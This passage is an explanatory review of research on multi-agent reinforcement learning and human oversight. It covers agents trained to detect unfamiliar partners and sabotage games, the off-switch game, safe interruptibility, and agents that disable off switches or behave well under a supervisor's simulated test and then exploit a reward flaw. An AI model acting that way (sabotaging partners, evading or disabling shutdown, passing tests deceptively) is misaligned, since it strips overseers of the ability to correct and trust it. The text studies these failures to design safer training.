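These results fit the idea that DORA misread people, but they don't rule out that it was too suspicious of them. People support each other's units in Diplomacy, so making an agent play more like people could correct excessive suspicion as well as strange conventions. The researchers measured how often each agent's policy matched the move a person made. To detect excessive suspicion, they would also need to know whether an agent expected more attacks than people carried out.

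### Racing against a champion

A racing drone has no teammates, but it and its rivals all lose if they collide. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in simulation to race against several others. It faced its own earlier versions 75% of the time and otherwise faced a pool of 20 other policies, including some that ignored other drones. The researchers then raced it on a real track against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion.

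The agent and Schaepper both finished every run when flying alone. In five one-on-one races, the agent always finished, while Schaepper completed 53% of the course on average before crashing. In four races with three agents and Schaepper, the agents averaged 92% and he averaged 58%. He explained that falling behind early pushes human pilots to take more risks. An agent and Schaepper touched in mid-air only once in the nine races, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

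Geles and colleagues suggest that self-play can teach safe behaviour without explicit safety constraints. But competition alone didn't make their racing drones cautious, because the reward function also penalised flying close to another drone. Collisions brought a further penalty and usually ended the race. When the researchers increased the penalty for flying close, the agents flew more safely and more slowly.

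Training against varied rivals seemed to help. Four agents that trained only with each other learned to avoid one another almost perfectly by taking different racing lines. But when each of them raced against copies of itself, they completed only about 60% of the course, compared with about 90% for the agent trained against varied rivals. Agents can evidently form conventions in competition too, if a clash is bad enough for both sides.

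The agents observed only the other racers' relative positions and velocities, so they had no direct way to tell whether a drone was flown by Schaepper or by a computer. They had also learned to block opponents. Their care around him is best understood as avoiding a crash with a rival that would set them back, which requires no concern for the rival's interests.

### One negotiation with three payoffs

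These games differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of competition. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) kept the game the same and changed the payoff. In the game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide a total of five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to at most 10 points. The players exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of what they will take. If the two lists together account for every item exactly, the deal goes through. Otherwise, both players score zero.

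If a player's own items are worth X and the other player's are worth Y, the player's reward is X + wY. The number w plays the same role as the weight on another player's reward in the earlier discussion of motives, except that the researchers built it into the reward. Suppose a deal gives the first player items worth 6 and the second player items worth 4.

| Payoff | w | First player's reward | Second player's reward | Reward without a deal |
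|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Mixed-motive** | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| **Strictly competitive** | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Under the strictly competitive payoff, the second player does better by making the deal fail. Any player can guarantee a score of at least zero by claiming every item, because either the two lists clash or the other player has claimed nothing. Guarded play in this version therefore means refusing most deals, and a model that refused most deals with a person would be playing well.

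Liao and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, play 500 games against itself, then trained it to imitate the dialogues that earned above-average rewards. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. They then recruited 60 online workers, paid them mostly according to the points they earned, and collected 1,175 dialogues between people and models. The table shows the results before and after self-play.

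| Payoff | Mean score with a copy | Mean score with people | Games with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 33% → 64% |
| **Mixed-motive** | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 13% → 77% |
| **Strictly competitive** | Always 0 | No full test | About 5% after training |

The last row is based on a preliminary trial. The competitive models failed to reach a deal in roughly 95% of games with people, so the researchers dropped the full human test and ran 100 games between the model from each round and GPT-4, a stronger model. Performance against GPT-4 didn't improve with training either, although the competitive models got better at reaching deals with their own copies.

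Liao and colleagues found that this happens because the model has learned to submit the other player's share instead of its own, although it looks like the refusal that the payoff encourages. If two copies agree to split three books, with two for the first and one for the second, the first asks for one and the second asks for two. The requests still add up to three, so the deal goes through with the shares swapped. A person who has agreed to take one book asks for one. The model, which was due two, also asks for one, so a book is left over and both score zero. The habit is a private convention, like the levers and the Hanabi hints, and involves no hostility towards the person.

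The payoff contributed to this failure indirectly. Few competitive games gave either player a positive reward, so the model had few successes to imitate and copied an accidental habit along with them. To get enough examples, the researchers also kept competitive games that ended in a deal worth zero to both players. The selection rule therefore changed along with the payoff, and it partly favored games that ended in any deal.

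Even the two successful conditions don't show a simple effect of the payoff. The mixed-motive model closed more deals with people than the cooperative model, though its interests were less aligned with theirs. The cooperative model's dialogues had grown much longer, and some people didn't finish reading long messages. The payoff also changed how people behaved. Before any self-play, GPT-3.5 scored far better with people in the cooperative game than in the mixed-motive one, partly because people who shared its reward helped it avoid mistakes.

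The models mostly learned to complete the game. In mixed-motive games with people, scores rose over the rounds of training, but this trend disappeared among games that ended in a deal. In a separate experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-3.5 on example games between people or between copies of GPT-4. Before any self-play, it scored 11.0 with people in the cooperative game and 4.2 to 4.8 in the mixed-motive game, close to the scores that ten rounds of self-play had produced.

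Each model also played with people under the same payoff it had trained on, so a competitive model that refused a fair deal would only have been doing what its game rewarded. To test whether competition leaves a lasting habit, researchers would have to start all three models from one that can already make deals, select their games in the same way, and then have each play the cooperative version with people.

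In the mixed-motive game, a model could gain by misstating what an item was worth to it. A 2017 experiment with this game by Mike Lewis and colleagues found that self-play increased lying. Liao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag messages that misstated values, proposed impossible splits or broke an agreement. The proportion flagged fell from 27% to 6% in the mixed-motive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. Much of the drop probably came from the model becoming less confused, but competing for a larger share didn't make it less honest overall, perhaps because a player who misleads the other risks losing the deal.

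## Can an agent learn to sabotage partners it does not recognise?

The self-play agents that failed with people in kitchens and card games had probably misread their human partners, but an agent can also learn to fail with strangers on purpose. Several research groups have produced such agents, mostly by accident, while trying to build better partners for humans. They rewarded new agents for scoring badly with earlier ones, and some of the new agents learned to recognise unfamiliar partners and sabotage the game.

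### Rewarding agents for failing together

Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play train many partners separately to make them varied, but the partners may still settle on similar conventions. Rewarding them for moving differently doesn't help much. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, give the example of two teams of cooks who divide the work the same way but walk different routes. Cooks from the two teams could swap places without doing any worse. The researchers therefore count two conventions as different only if an agent following one scores badly with an agent following the other.

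Cross-play minimisation turns this measure into a training objective. In the version that Sarkar and colleagues use, the researchers train agents one at a time, and each new agent π tries to maximise

J(π, π) − α J(π, π*)

J is the average shared reward a pair earns, so the first term is the agent's score with a copy of itself. π* is the earlier agent it currently scores best with, and α sets how heavily that score counts against it.

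The players still share every reward, but training reverses the sign for the agent when its partner is a stranger, so a shared reward of u is worth −αu to the agent. This is equivalent to the agent adding the other player's reward to its own with a weight w of −(1 + α). The objective therefore favours a w below −1, which ordinary cooperative training selects against.

### The misplaced plate

The researchers hoped that agents would lower their scores with strangers by finding new ways to cook. But Sarkar and colleagues use two cooks in Overcooked to illustrate an easier way to lower those scores.

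1. The blue cook puts a plate in a strange place at the start of the game. This is a handshake, a signal that reveals who the partner is.
2. If the green cook is a copy of the blue one, it picks up the plate, and the two make soup as usual.
3. If the green cook is a stranger, it ignores the plate and goes on fetching onions.
4. The blue cook sees that the plate hasn't moved and spoils the game, for example by doing nothing until time runs out.

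Suppose a pair can make 10 soups, α is 0.5, and the handshake reduces output by a fifth of a soup. The table compares three strategies for the new agent.

| Strategy | Soups with a copy | Soups with the earlier agent | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use the earlier agent's convention** | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Find a truly different convention** | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| **Use the earlier agent's convention, with a handshake and sabotage** | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |

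The saboteur wins without learning anything new about cooking. Its score with a copy of itself barely drops, because two copies never leave the plate untouched and so never reach the point where sabotage begins.

Sarkar and colleagues measured sabotage in a smaller game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spots, and each must move one or two spots on each of two turns. They earn a point whenever they land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so no sensible player would do it. After cross-play minimisation, however, a player stepped off in 16% of games between the new agent and the earlier one.

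### Throwing the game in Hanabi

The clearest case comes from *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023). A Hanabi team has three lives and loses one each time a player misplays a card. The researchers trained agents that played three quarters of their games with a copy of themselves and the rest with one of four existing bots. In the games with bots, the training program reversed the reward.

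The agents averaged almost 24 points out of 25 with copies of themselves and practically zero with the bot they had trained against. To find out why, Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that it knew from hints was unplayable. Depending on the bot, agents did this 1.14 to 2.36 times a game. The lowest figure probably understates the sabotage because that agent's partner mostly gave colour hints, which seldom prove a card unplayable. The agent instead played cards it knew nothing about.

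These agents used accurate information about their own hands to lose lives, picking out cards they knew to be useless. An agent confused by unfamiliar hints would also make mistakes, but it would have no reason to single out those cards.

When Cui and colleagues paired each agent with the three bots it had never trained with, it still played an average of 1.57 cards a game that it knew were unplayable. One of the bots had learned by imitating human players, so it was the closest thing in the study to a human stranger. Agents that had trained against a different bot averaged between 0.1 and 3.3 points with this human-like bot. The other three bots, which had not been trained to fail with any partner, averaged between 9 and 16 points with it.

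The agents seem to have learned a rule closer to "spoil the game unless the partner is a copy of me" than to "spoil the game with that bot". This isn't very surprising, since each agent had met only one kind of outsider and was never rewarded for sparing any other. An agent that had also been rewarded for helping some outsiders might have learned a narrower rule.

### Making the signal unreliable

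With mixed-play, Sarkar and colleagues' remedy, an agent cannot reliably tell from a failed handshake how the game will be scored. Each game starts with a phase of random length in which the program repeatedly chooses at random whether the new agent or the earlier one controls each player. The new agent then takes over both players without warning and earns the normal reward from that point on. An agent that sees an untouched plate may therefore be about to work with its own copy, in which case sabotage would lower its reward.

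Mixed-play counteracts the reward for sabotage but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent reaches a position in a share c of its games with strangers and a share m of its mixed-play games, and that cooperating from there would earn G points in either kind of game. If α is the weight on the penalty for scoring with strangers and β is the weight on mixed-play, cooperating adds βmG to the training score and subtracts αcG. Sabotage stops raising the training score only when βm is greater than αc.

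The Balance Beam results show how the weight matters. The highest possible score is 2.

| Weight on mixed-play (β) | Score with a copy | Score with the earlier agent | Games with the earlier agent in which a player steps off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| **0.25** | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| **0.5** | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| **1** | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

At a weight of 0.25, the agent no longer stepped off the line, but it still made poor moves to keep its score with the stranger low. At a weight of 1, it copied the earlier agent's convention in 24% of games, which defeated the purpose of training a different partner.

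The researchers then used eight Overcooked agents trained with mixed-play to train a further agent, and 25 people played with it in Coordination Ring. Each human-agent pair delivered an average of 3.68 soups, compared with 2.48 when the agent's eight training partners had not used mixed-play and 2.08 with an ordinary self-play agent. None of these people played directly with a saboteur, so the study measures how useful such agents are for training other agents, not how they treat humans.

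Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that mixed-play can fail when signalling carries no penalty, because agents can repeat a handshake at every step and immediately detect when a copy has taken over.

### Rewriting the past

Cui and colleagues found a stronger remedy that depends on hidden information. Because Hanabi players can't see their own cards, the same hints suggest different hands depending on who gave them. At each move in training, the program chooses between two accounts of the game so far. In one, the bot that the agent is meant to differ from made all the earlier moves. The program gives the agent a hand that fits this account, has the agent and the bot make one move each, and reverses the reward. In the other account, an earlier version of the agent made the moves, a copy replies, and the reward is normal. Both accounts fit everything the agent has seen, so it can't tell from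 the history whether the next points will count for or against it.

Agents trained this way still scored 1.9 to 9.1 points with the bots they were meant to differ from, but they knowingly played at most 0.1 unplayable cards a game. They caused only 1.42 of the three lost lives in a typical failed game, compared with 2.67 for the saboteurs. Their low scores therefore came mostly from mismatched conventions.

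The method wouldn't work in Overcooked, where both cooks can see the whole kitchen. A plate left untouched on the counter is clear evidence that the partner is a stranger, because no hidden information could explain why they left it there.

### Practising from every position

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) uses simulation to extend the idea behind mixed-play. The program takes positions that the agent reached with a stranger, simulates what would happen if a copy of the agent replaced the stranger, and rewards the agent for playing well from there. Mixed-play tests the agent from only one such position per game, so the agent never practises many of the positions that follow a failed handshake.

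They measured sabotage in a simple task where two moving points must meet at one of four landmarks. An agent could ruin the task by leaving the area, which ended the game. They trained eight agents with each method and recorded how often games with unfamiliar partners ended early.

| Method | Games with strangers that ended early |
|---|---|
| **Cross-play minimisation alone** | 59% |
| **With mixed-play** | 9% |
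| **With simulated practice** | 1.1% |

The mixed-play figure comes entirely from the last two of the eight agents, one of which ended 57% of its games early. Each new agent had to differ from all the earlier ones, and by then seven or eight agents had only four landmarks to share. Sabotage may have become more attractive once no new convention was left to find.

The simulations in this test used the task's exact equations of motion. For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues instead used a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next. They didn't count sabotage there because it is hard to define in a more complex game. In Cramped Room, their agents delivered 10.23 soups when each was paired with a copy of itself and 0.43 when they were paired with one another. The low score could come from sabotage or from clashing conventions.

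### Sabotage without a handshake

The remedies so far all try to stop an agent from working out who its partner is. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that this can't be enough, and they prove it with a single-move game. Player X chooses a row, player Y chooses a column, and both receive the number shown.

| | C | D | E |
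|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher wants two different teams. The obvious solution is for one team to play A and C and the other to play B and E, so that each team earns 1. If the teams swap partners, the new pairs play A with E and B with C, and both pairs earn 0.

Cross-play minimisation prefers another answer, in which the first team's player Y switches from C to D. That team now earns 0.9, but when the second team's player X meets this player Y, they play B and D and earn −1. With the weight of 0.25 on cross-play that Lauffer and colleagues use in their experiments, the total scores are

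A and C, B and E: (1 + 1) − 0.25 × (0 + 0) = 2

A and D, B and E: (0.9 + 1) − 0.25 × (0 − 1) = 2.15

Any weight above 0.1 makes D the better choice for player Y, even though D scores worse than C with every partner. D earns 0.9 instead of 1 with Y's own team, and −1 instead of 0 with the other team. Y chooses D because the damage to the other team outweighs the small loss with its own. Neither player sees anything before moving, so there is no handshake to disrupt and no clue about the partner to hide. An agent can therefore harm strangers without being able to recognise them.

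Lauffer and colleagues solve this by allowing only policies that are a best response to some possible partner, meaning that no other policy would earn more with that partner. This rules out D, since C always earns more. It allows C, which is best if player X is likely to play A, and E, which is best if X is likely to play B. This leaves the two teams the researcher wanted.

Rational Policy Gradient applies this rule by giving each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent earns reward mainly by scoring well with its manipulator. The manipulator calculates how changes in its own play would alter what the agent learns, and steers the agent towards conventions that clash with those of the other agents. Only the manipulator earns reward when the agents fail together, and the researchers discard it after training.

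In Cramped Room, two agents trained by plain cross-play minimisation scored 240 points with their copies and 1.25 with each other. Agents trained with mixed-play scored 220 and 2. Both kinds of agent stood in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner couldn't finish a dish. Agents trained with manipulators scored 240 both with their copies and with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen allows few truly different conventions, so agents trained to differ will score badly together only if they sabotage.

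That makes Loo and colleagues' 0.43 soups in the same kitchen look suspicious. But it isn't conclusive, because Lauffer and colleagues also found a cooperative way to defeat one self-play agent there. That agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise round each other, and it scored only 4.6 points with a partner that went anticlockwise.

In another game, two players collect red or green coins and earn a reward if their colours match. Agents with manipulators began by collecting different colours, but when they met a stranger with the other colour, they went back for a matching coin. Agents trained with mixed-play reduced the reward to zero. When the researchers added a square that took points from both players whenever either stood on it, those agents went there on purpose.

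The method has no guarantee of success, and it took about three times as long as cross-play minimisation without manipulators.

### A safety stop or a sabotage?

*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) points out a gap in the best-response rule. An agent can be an ideal partner for someone and still commit sabotage in positions that this partner never reaches. The blue cook could pass the test this way, because its copy always picks up the plate. *ROTATE* instead rewards an agent for remaining a competent partner in every position it meets in training, including those it reaches with strangers.

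The test used a five-turn game in which either player can end play at once, which loses the team one point. Without the extra reward, agents trained to expose a partner's weaknesses were almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the 341 possible positions. With the reward, the chance of their ending it was close to zero in every position.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by limiting the choice of partners. They first train a network to imitate a range of cooperative players, then freeze it. A second program searches for the imitated players that the learning agent handles worst, but this program can't teach them to sabotage. In games with people, the resulting agent did better than agents from five other methods.

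Wang and colleagues also explain why sabotage is hard to identify from behaviour alone. They imagine a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the game if its partner comes too close. It cooks well with its usual partner, who keeps clear. The chef may have learned to stop because it was trained to put safety first, or because stopping lowers its score with strangers. Its behaviour would look the same in either case. Wang and colleagues therefore define sabotage by what the training objective rewards. A researcher who knows how the robot was trained can apply this definition, but a supervisor who can only watch it work cannot.

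### What happens without the reward?

Cui and colleagues' Hanabi agents distinguished their own copies from other players, including players they had never met, and acted on the difference. Ordinary self-play agents probably can't do this. The result fits Mon-Williams and colleagues' finding that agents learn about their partners when the knowledge is useful. It was useful to the Hanabi agents because their partner's identity determined whether points counted for or against them.

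But training explicitly rewarded sabotaging outsiders, whereas the worry about overseers is that an agent might turn on a person without ever having been rewarded for opposing anyone like her. In the Hanabi result, only the spread of sabotage from one bot to the other three went unrewarded. That spread took little generalisation, because the new partners were playing the same game with the same rules and scoring. All four bots were also trying to get a high score, so the results don't show whether the agent aimed to frustrate its partner or had simply learned to lower the score.

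Adversarial self-play gives an agent little reason to learn this distinction. In a two-player contest, the agent's copy is its opponent, so it has no partner to recognise and spare. In a team game like Dota 2, copies play on both sides, so enemies and allies would answer a handshake the same way. The agent can also already identify its allies from the team labels.

An overseer could still trigger sabotage in an agent that had learned a handshake, even if the agent had not detected her. Suppose two copies are cooking together and she briefly holds the green cook still. The plate stays where it is, so the blue cook sees what it would see with a stranger and might spoil the game, although its partner is a copy. A researcher could test this with existing saboteurs. To test whether competition alone can produce a similar reaction, the researcher would need to repeat the experiment with agents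 that had trained only in zero-sum games and had never earned reward for failing with a partner.

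## How does an agent respond when a human overrides or stops it?

The people in the cooking, card and racing experiments could get in an agent's way, but none of them could override it. When a supervisor can stop an agent, the agent may be able to prevent her from doing so. An agent that models her as an opponent has a reason to do this, but so does an agent that doesn't model her and receives less reward whenever she steps in.

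### The off-switch game

One can use the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to calculate how much an opponent model would matter. In this game, the robot's goal is to benefit a human, but it is uncertain whether its plan would do so. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the human's decision.

Suppose the plan is worth +5 with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

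| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act at once** | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Wait for an overseer who shares its aim** | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| **Wait for an opponent** | 0 | −5 | −2 |

An overseer who shares the robot's aim stops only bad plans. An opponent stops only good ones. If q is the probability that the overseer is an opponent, waiting is worth

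3(1 − q) − 2q = 3 − 5q

This is more than 1, the value of acting at once, only when q is below 0.4. Two robots with the same goal and the same information about the plan can therefore behave in opposite ways if they hold different beliefs about the overseer. A guarded robot would compare 1 with −2 and bypass her even if q were 0.01.

The threshold depends on how sure the robot is of its plan. If the plan is good with probability g, which is at least 0.5, and the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should wait only when q, the probability that the overseer is an opponent, is below 1 − g. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan would bypass someone it thought had a 6% chance of being an opponent, so a slight suspicion can make a confident agent hard to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, in which a robot that is certain what its plan is worth defers only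 to a perfectly rational human. They add that this can be the right behaviour, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

A robot that bypasses the overseer may expect mistakes rather than hostility, though. Suppose she is friendly but stops a good plan, or allows a bad one, with probability e. Waiting is then worth 3 − 5e, the same formula as before. So a robot will act at once if it thinks she is 50% likely to be an opponent, and also if it thinks she is friendly but wrong half the time.

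The two robots would react differently if they saw her decide correctly. The first should conclude that she is friendly and start waiting, because an opponent who always decides wrongly could not have made that decision. The second would learn nothing new and should keep bypassing her.

A robot may also believe that the human's decisions are unrelated to the quality of its plans. If it expects a plan to be worth 1, and she will allow the plan with a fixed probability p whatever it is actually worth, the robot can expect p × 1 from waiting for her decision, which is never more than the 1 it expects from acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot that might be struck by lightning. An agent that has just finished self-play training seems at least as likely to make this mistake as to expect hostility, because it has never experienced a stop that carried information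 about its plan.

Modeling the human as an opponent would also change what the robot learns from being stopped. A robot convinced that it faced an opponent would take every correction as proof that its plan had been good, whereas it would take a stop from an ally to mean that the plan was bad.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs about the plan and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A robot that shares the human's aims still won't always defer to her. As Hudson points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), when the robot and the human have different information, a request to shut down doesn't necessarily show that shutting down is best. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models this situation. A robot that knows something the human doesn't may have a reason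 to bypass her even if it trusts her completely.

### Being stopped as lost reward

Most trained agents pursue a fixed reward instead of trying to work out what a human wants, so for them being stopped usually just means losing reward. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to train agents that don't adapt to such losses, unlike the warehouse robot in their example, which learns to stay indoors because a human keeps shutting it down in the rain.

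They begin by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. When the human presses the button, an interruption policy, π_INT, takes over and might, for example, stop all movement. In state s, the robot then carries out action a with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s)

π is the robot's own policy, I(s) is 1 if the situation calls for an interruption and 0 if it doesn't (or a value in between), and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. θ has to start below 1, because a robot that always stops at the door never learns what is outside. It then rises towards 1. One schedule that meets the paper's conditions is θ = 1 − 1/log t at step t. Under this schedule, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stop signals after a million steps.

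An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training have no lasting effect on its own policy. It should end up acting as well as it would if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to prevent or seek interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, store a Q-value for each action in each state. After every step, they move the Q-value of the latest action towards a target.

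Q-learning: r + γ × (Q-value of the best next action)

Sarsa: r + γ × (Q-value of the next action the agent actually takes)

With γ set to 1 for simplicity, Q-learning gives stepping outside the warehouse a value of 1, the reward for carrying in a box, because it uses the value of the best next action even on days when the human prevents that action. This is more than the 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. Sarsa averages over deliveries and shutdowns, which gives the 0.5 calculated earlier, so the robot stays inside.

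Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They fix Sarsa by sampling the next action in its update target from the robot's own policy, even when the human has forced a different action. Without this fix, a Sarsa robot avoids shutdowns as it would any hazard in its environment, such as a slippery floor.

The proofs don't cover methods that adjust the policy directly, without learning Q-values. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agents with such a method, so the proofs don't establish how those agents would respond to a stop button. Indifference to interruptions also isn't always desirable. For example, if a human switches a robot off at two every morning, the robot should first put down whatever it is carrying.

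### Which agents adapt to an override?

Langlois and Everitt extend this analysis to almost any kind of override. Their model, the modified-action Markov decision process, has six parts:

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ)

S and A are the sets of possible states and actions, P_S gives the probability of each next state, R is the reward and γ is the discount. P_A, introduced earlier, gives the probability that the agent carries out each action after any intervention by a supervisor. P_A can depend on the agent's whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulation before letting it act.

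An agent can avoid such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states in which the supervisor has less control, for example by hiding or by disabling an off switch. An algorithm that favours such states has an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also adopt a policy that the supervisor is less likely to interfere with, perhaps because it looks harmless when she inspects it. An algorithm that favours such policies has what Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial policy incentive. Despite the names, an agent can have both incentives without representing the supervisor at all.

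Algorithms that maximise total reward directly favour disabling an off switch if doing so raises the reward, whatever the reason for the rise. Evolution strategies, for instance, try many variations of a policy and move towards those that score best.

Q-learning has neither incentive. It looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

and P_A appears nowhere in this equation. The supervisor changes which actions the agent gets to try, but if it still tries every action in every state often enough, it learns the policy that would be best without her. Ordinary Sarsa falls in between. It takes account of modifications in later steps but not in the current one, which gives it an adversarial state incentive only.

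Langlois and Everitt tested this with a task that has a flaw in its reward. The agent chooses between a real version and a simulated version, and 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. Completing the task properly earns 2 points in reality and 0 in simulation, while exploiting the flaw earns 3 points in reality and 1 in simulation. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If it exploits the flaw there, she makes it abort the real task, and it loses 3 points.

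Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Version it chooses | What it does in simulation | What it tries in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | Real | Exploits | Exploits, but has to abort | −2.6 |
| **Ordinary Sarsa** | Simulated | Exploits | Exploits, but has to abort | 0.6 |
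| **Evolution strategies** | Real | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that always completed the task properly would average a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies beat that by producing a policy that behaves well under test and cheats afterwards. The algorithm only compared total rewards, although the resulting policy looks like a plan to deceive an enemy. Q-learning kept cheating openly, even though this lowered its reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that open cheating may be the better outcome, because it shows the supervisor that the reward has a flaw.

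In a second task, the agent could press a button to disable its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning left the switch alone, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa or evolution strategies disabled it. In a third task, the agent could get a small reward by drinking whisky that made 90% of its later actions random. This time the Q-learning agents drank the whisky and the others avoided it. Q-learning does not account for changes to the agent's actions, whether they come from a supervisor or from damage to the agent itself.

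A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing what the agent records. If the agent records the action it selected rather than the one it carried out, Q-learning treats the change to its action as part of the world and adapts to it.

Another experiment by Langlois and Everitt comes close to simulating a hostile overseer, although they don't present it that way. An agent assigns a probability to each of three options, worth 1, 0 and −1, and a fixed rule then favours the options to which it gave the lowest probability. Q-learning kept giving the best option the highest probability and averaged a reward of −0.46. Evolution strategies gave the worst option a probability of 65% and the best only 2%, and averaged 0.55.

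Adapting to a contrary overseer taught the agent to misstate its choices, a habit that would hurt both sides if the overseer became more helpful. If the overseer let the agent have what it asked for, the agent would average 0.02 − 0.65 = −0.63 until it learned otherwise. REINFORCE, a simple method that adjusts the policy directly, behaved differently from all the other methods here. It averaged −0.54, and Langlois and Everitt leave the explanation to future work.

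### When overrides are attacks

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, trained agents to cope with an adversary that sometimes takes control of them. In the main version, the agent's own action goes ahead with probability 1 − α. With probability α, the adversary picks the action, and it learns to pick whatever hurts the agent's reward most. The agent therefore carries out action a with probability

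(1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

where π̄ is the adversary's policy. This has the same form as Orseau and Armstrong's formula, with an opponent in place of the interruption policy. The two projects have opposite goals, however, since Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to learn as if nobody would override it, and Tessler and colleagues want it to be ready for the worst override possible.

The agent and the adversary play a zero-sum game. This is the nearest existing case of an agent that learns to treat an override as an attack, although it isn't quite self-play because the adversary is a separate network with different powers.

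Tessler and colleagues wanted to make robots robust to events such as a sudden push. They trained simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper, with α set to 0.1, then tested them without the adversary. In most tasks, these robots outperformed ordinary ones, both when random actions sometimes replaced their own and when nothing disturbed them. They did worse than ordinary robots at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was strong enough to stop them from learning the task.

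The attacks themselves seem to have contributed to the improvement, which disappeared when the researchers kept the same training objective but let the agent gather experience undisturbed.

None of the main tests replaced the adversary with someone helpful, but the formula suggests what would happen if one did. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a short route along the edge of a loading dock for a reward of 1, or a wider route for a reward of 0.9. The adversary takes over on one trip in ten. On the short route, it drives the robot off the edge, for a penalty of 5. On the wide route, it can only waste the trip.

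| Who takes over on one trip in ten | Average reward, short route | Average reward, wide route |
|---|---|---|
| **An adversary** | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0 = 0.81 |
| **A supervisor who finishes the trip safely** | 1 | 0.9 |

Training with the adversary teaches the robot to take the wide route. If its developers then freeze the network and replace the adversary with the supervisor, the robot still takes the wide route and loses 0.1 on every trip, even though the threat is gone. But it is avoiding the edge rather than the supervisor, who might welcome its caution.

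The robot never learned to resist being overridden because nothing it did could change how often that happened. When α, the probability of an override, is the same in every state, training rewards an agent for being in states where an override does little harm, but never for preventing one. Tessler and colleagues mention that α could instead vary from state to state. An agent trained that way could earn more reward by staying where the adversary had the least control, and it might later stay out of range of a supervisor's stop button for the same reason. An agent trained with equally harmful random faults might do the same, however, so only a comparison between the two would show whether facing an opponent made a difference.

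An agent trained on attacks might still have no particular expectations of a supervisor. In these tasks, the robot can choose its actions well from its current position and speed alone, so its policy doesn't need to detect that an override has just happened. An agent with memory, however, could learn that overrides always push it the wrong way, and undo each one at the next step. If a supervisor steered such a robot around a patch of spilled oil, the robot would steer straight back toward the oil.

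### Overrides as help, or as punishment

Recent work on robot learning mostly assumes that the person taking over is trying to help. In *Res-HIL* (2026), an operator can take control of a robot at any moment, and does so when the robot's motion is likely to cause failure or damage. Half of every training batch comes from demonstrations and these interventions, so that the rare corrections still affect what the robot learns.

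*UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews several ways researchers have used human takeovers to train robots. Some systems treat the human's actions as the correct ones to learn, and one also uses takeovers as evidence of how much the human trusts the robot. Another gives the robot a negative reward when a takeover begins. The designer's choice of training signal can therefore change what a robot learns from the same intervention, and the robot doesn't have to model the human to learn it.

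Copying human corrections exactly may not be the best way to use them. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), a robot that learned to reproduce corrections succeeded in 3, 5 and 3 out of 12 attempts at three tasks. A robot that used the corrections only to narrow down its options, then learned from reward, succeeded in 12, 7 and 8. *Q-OIL* (2026) finds that people decide when to intervene by considering the robot's progress over a short period, not just its latest mistake. A robot that attributed every takeover to its most recent action would therefore sometimes be wrong, and would predict its supervisor badly even without expecting any hostility from her.

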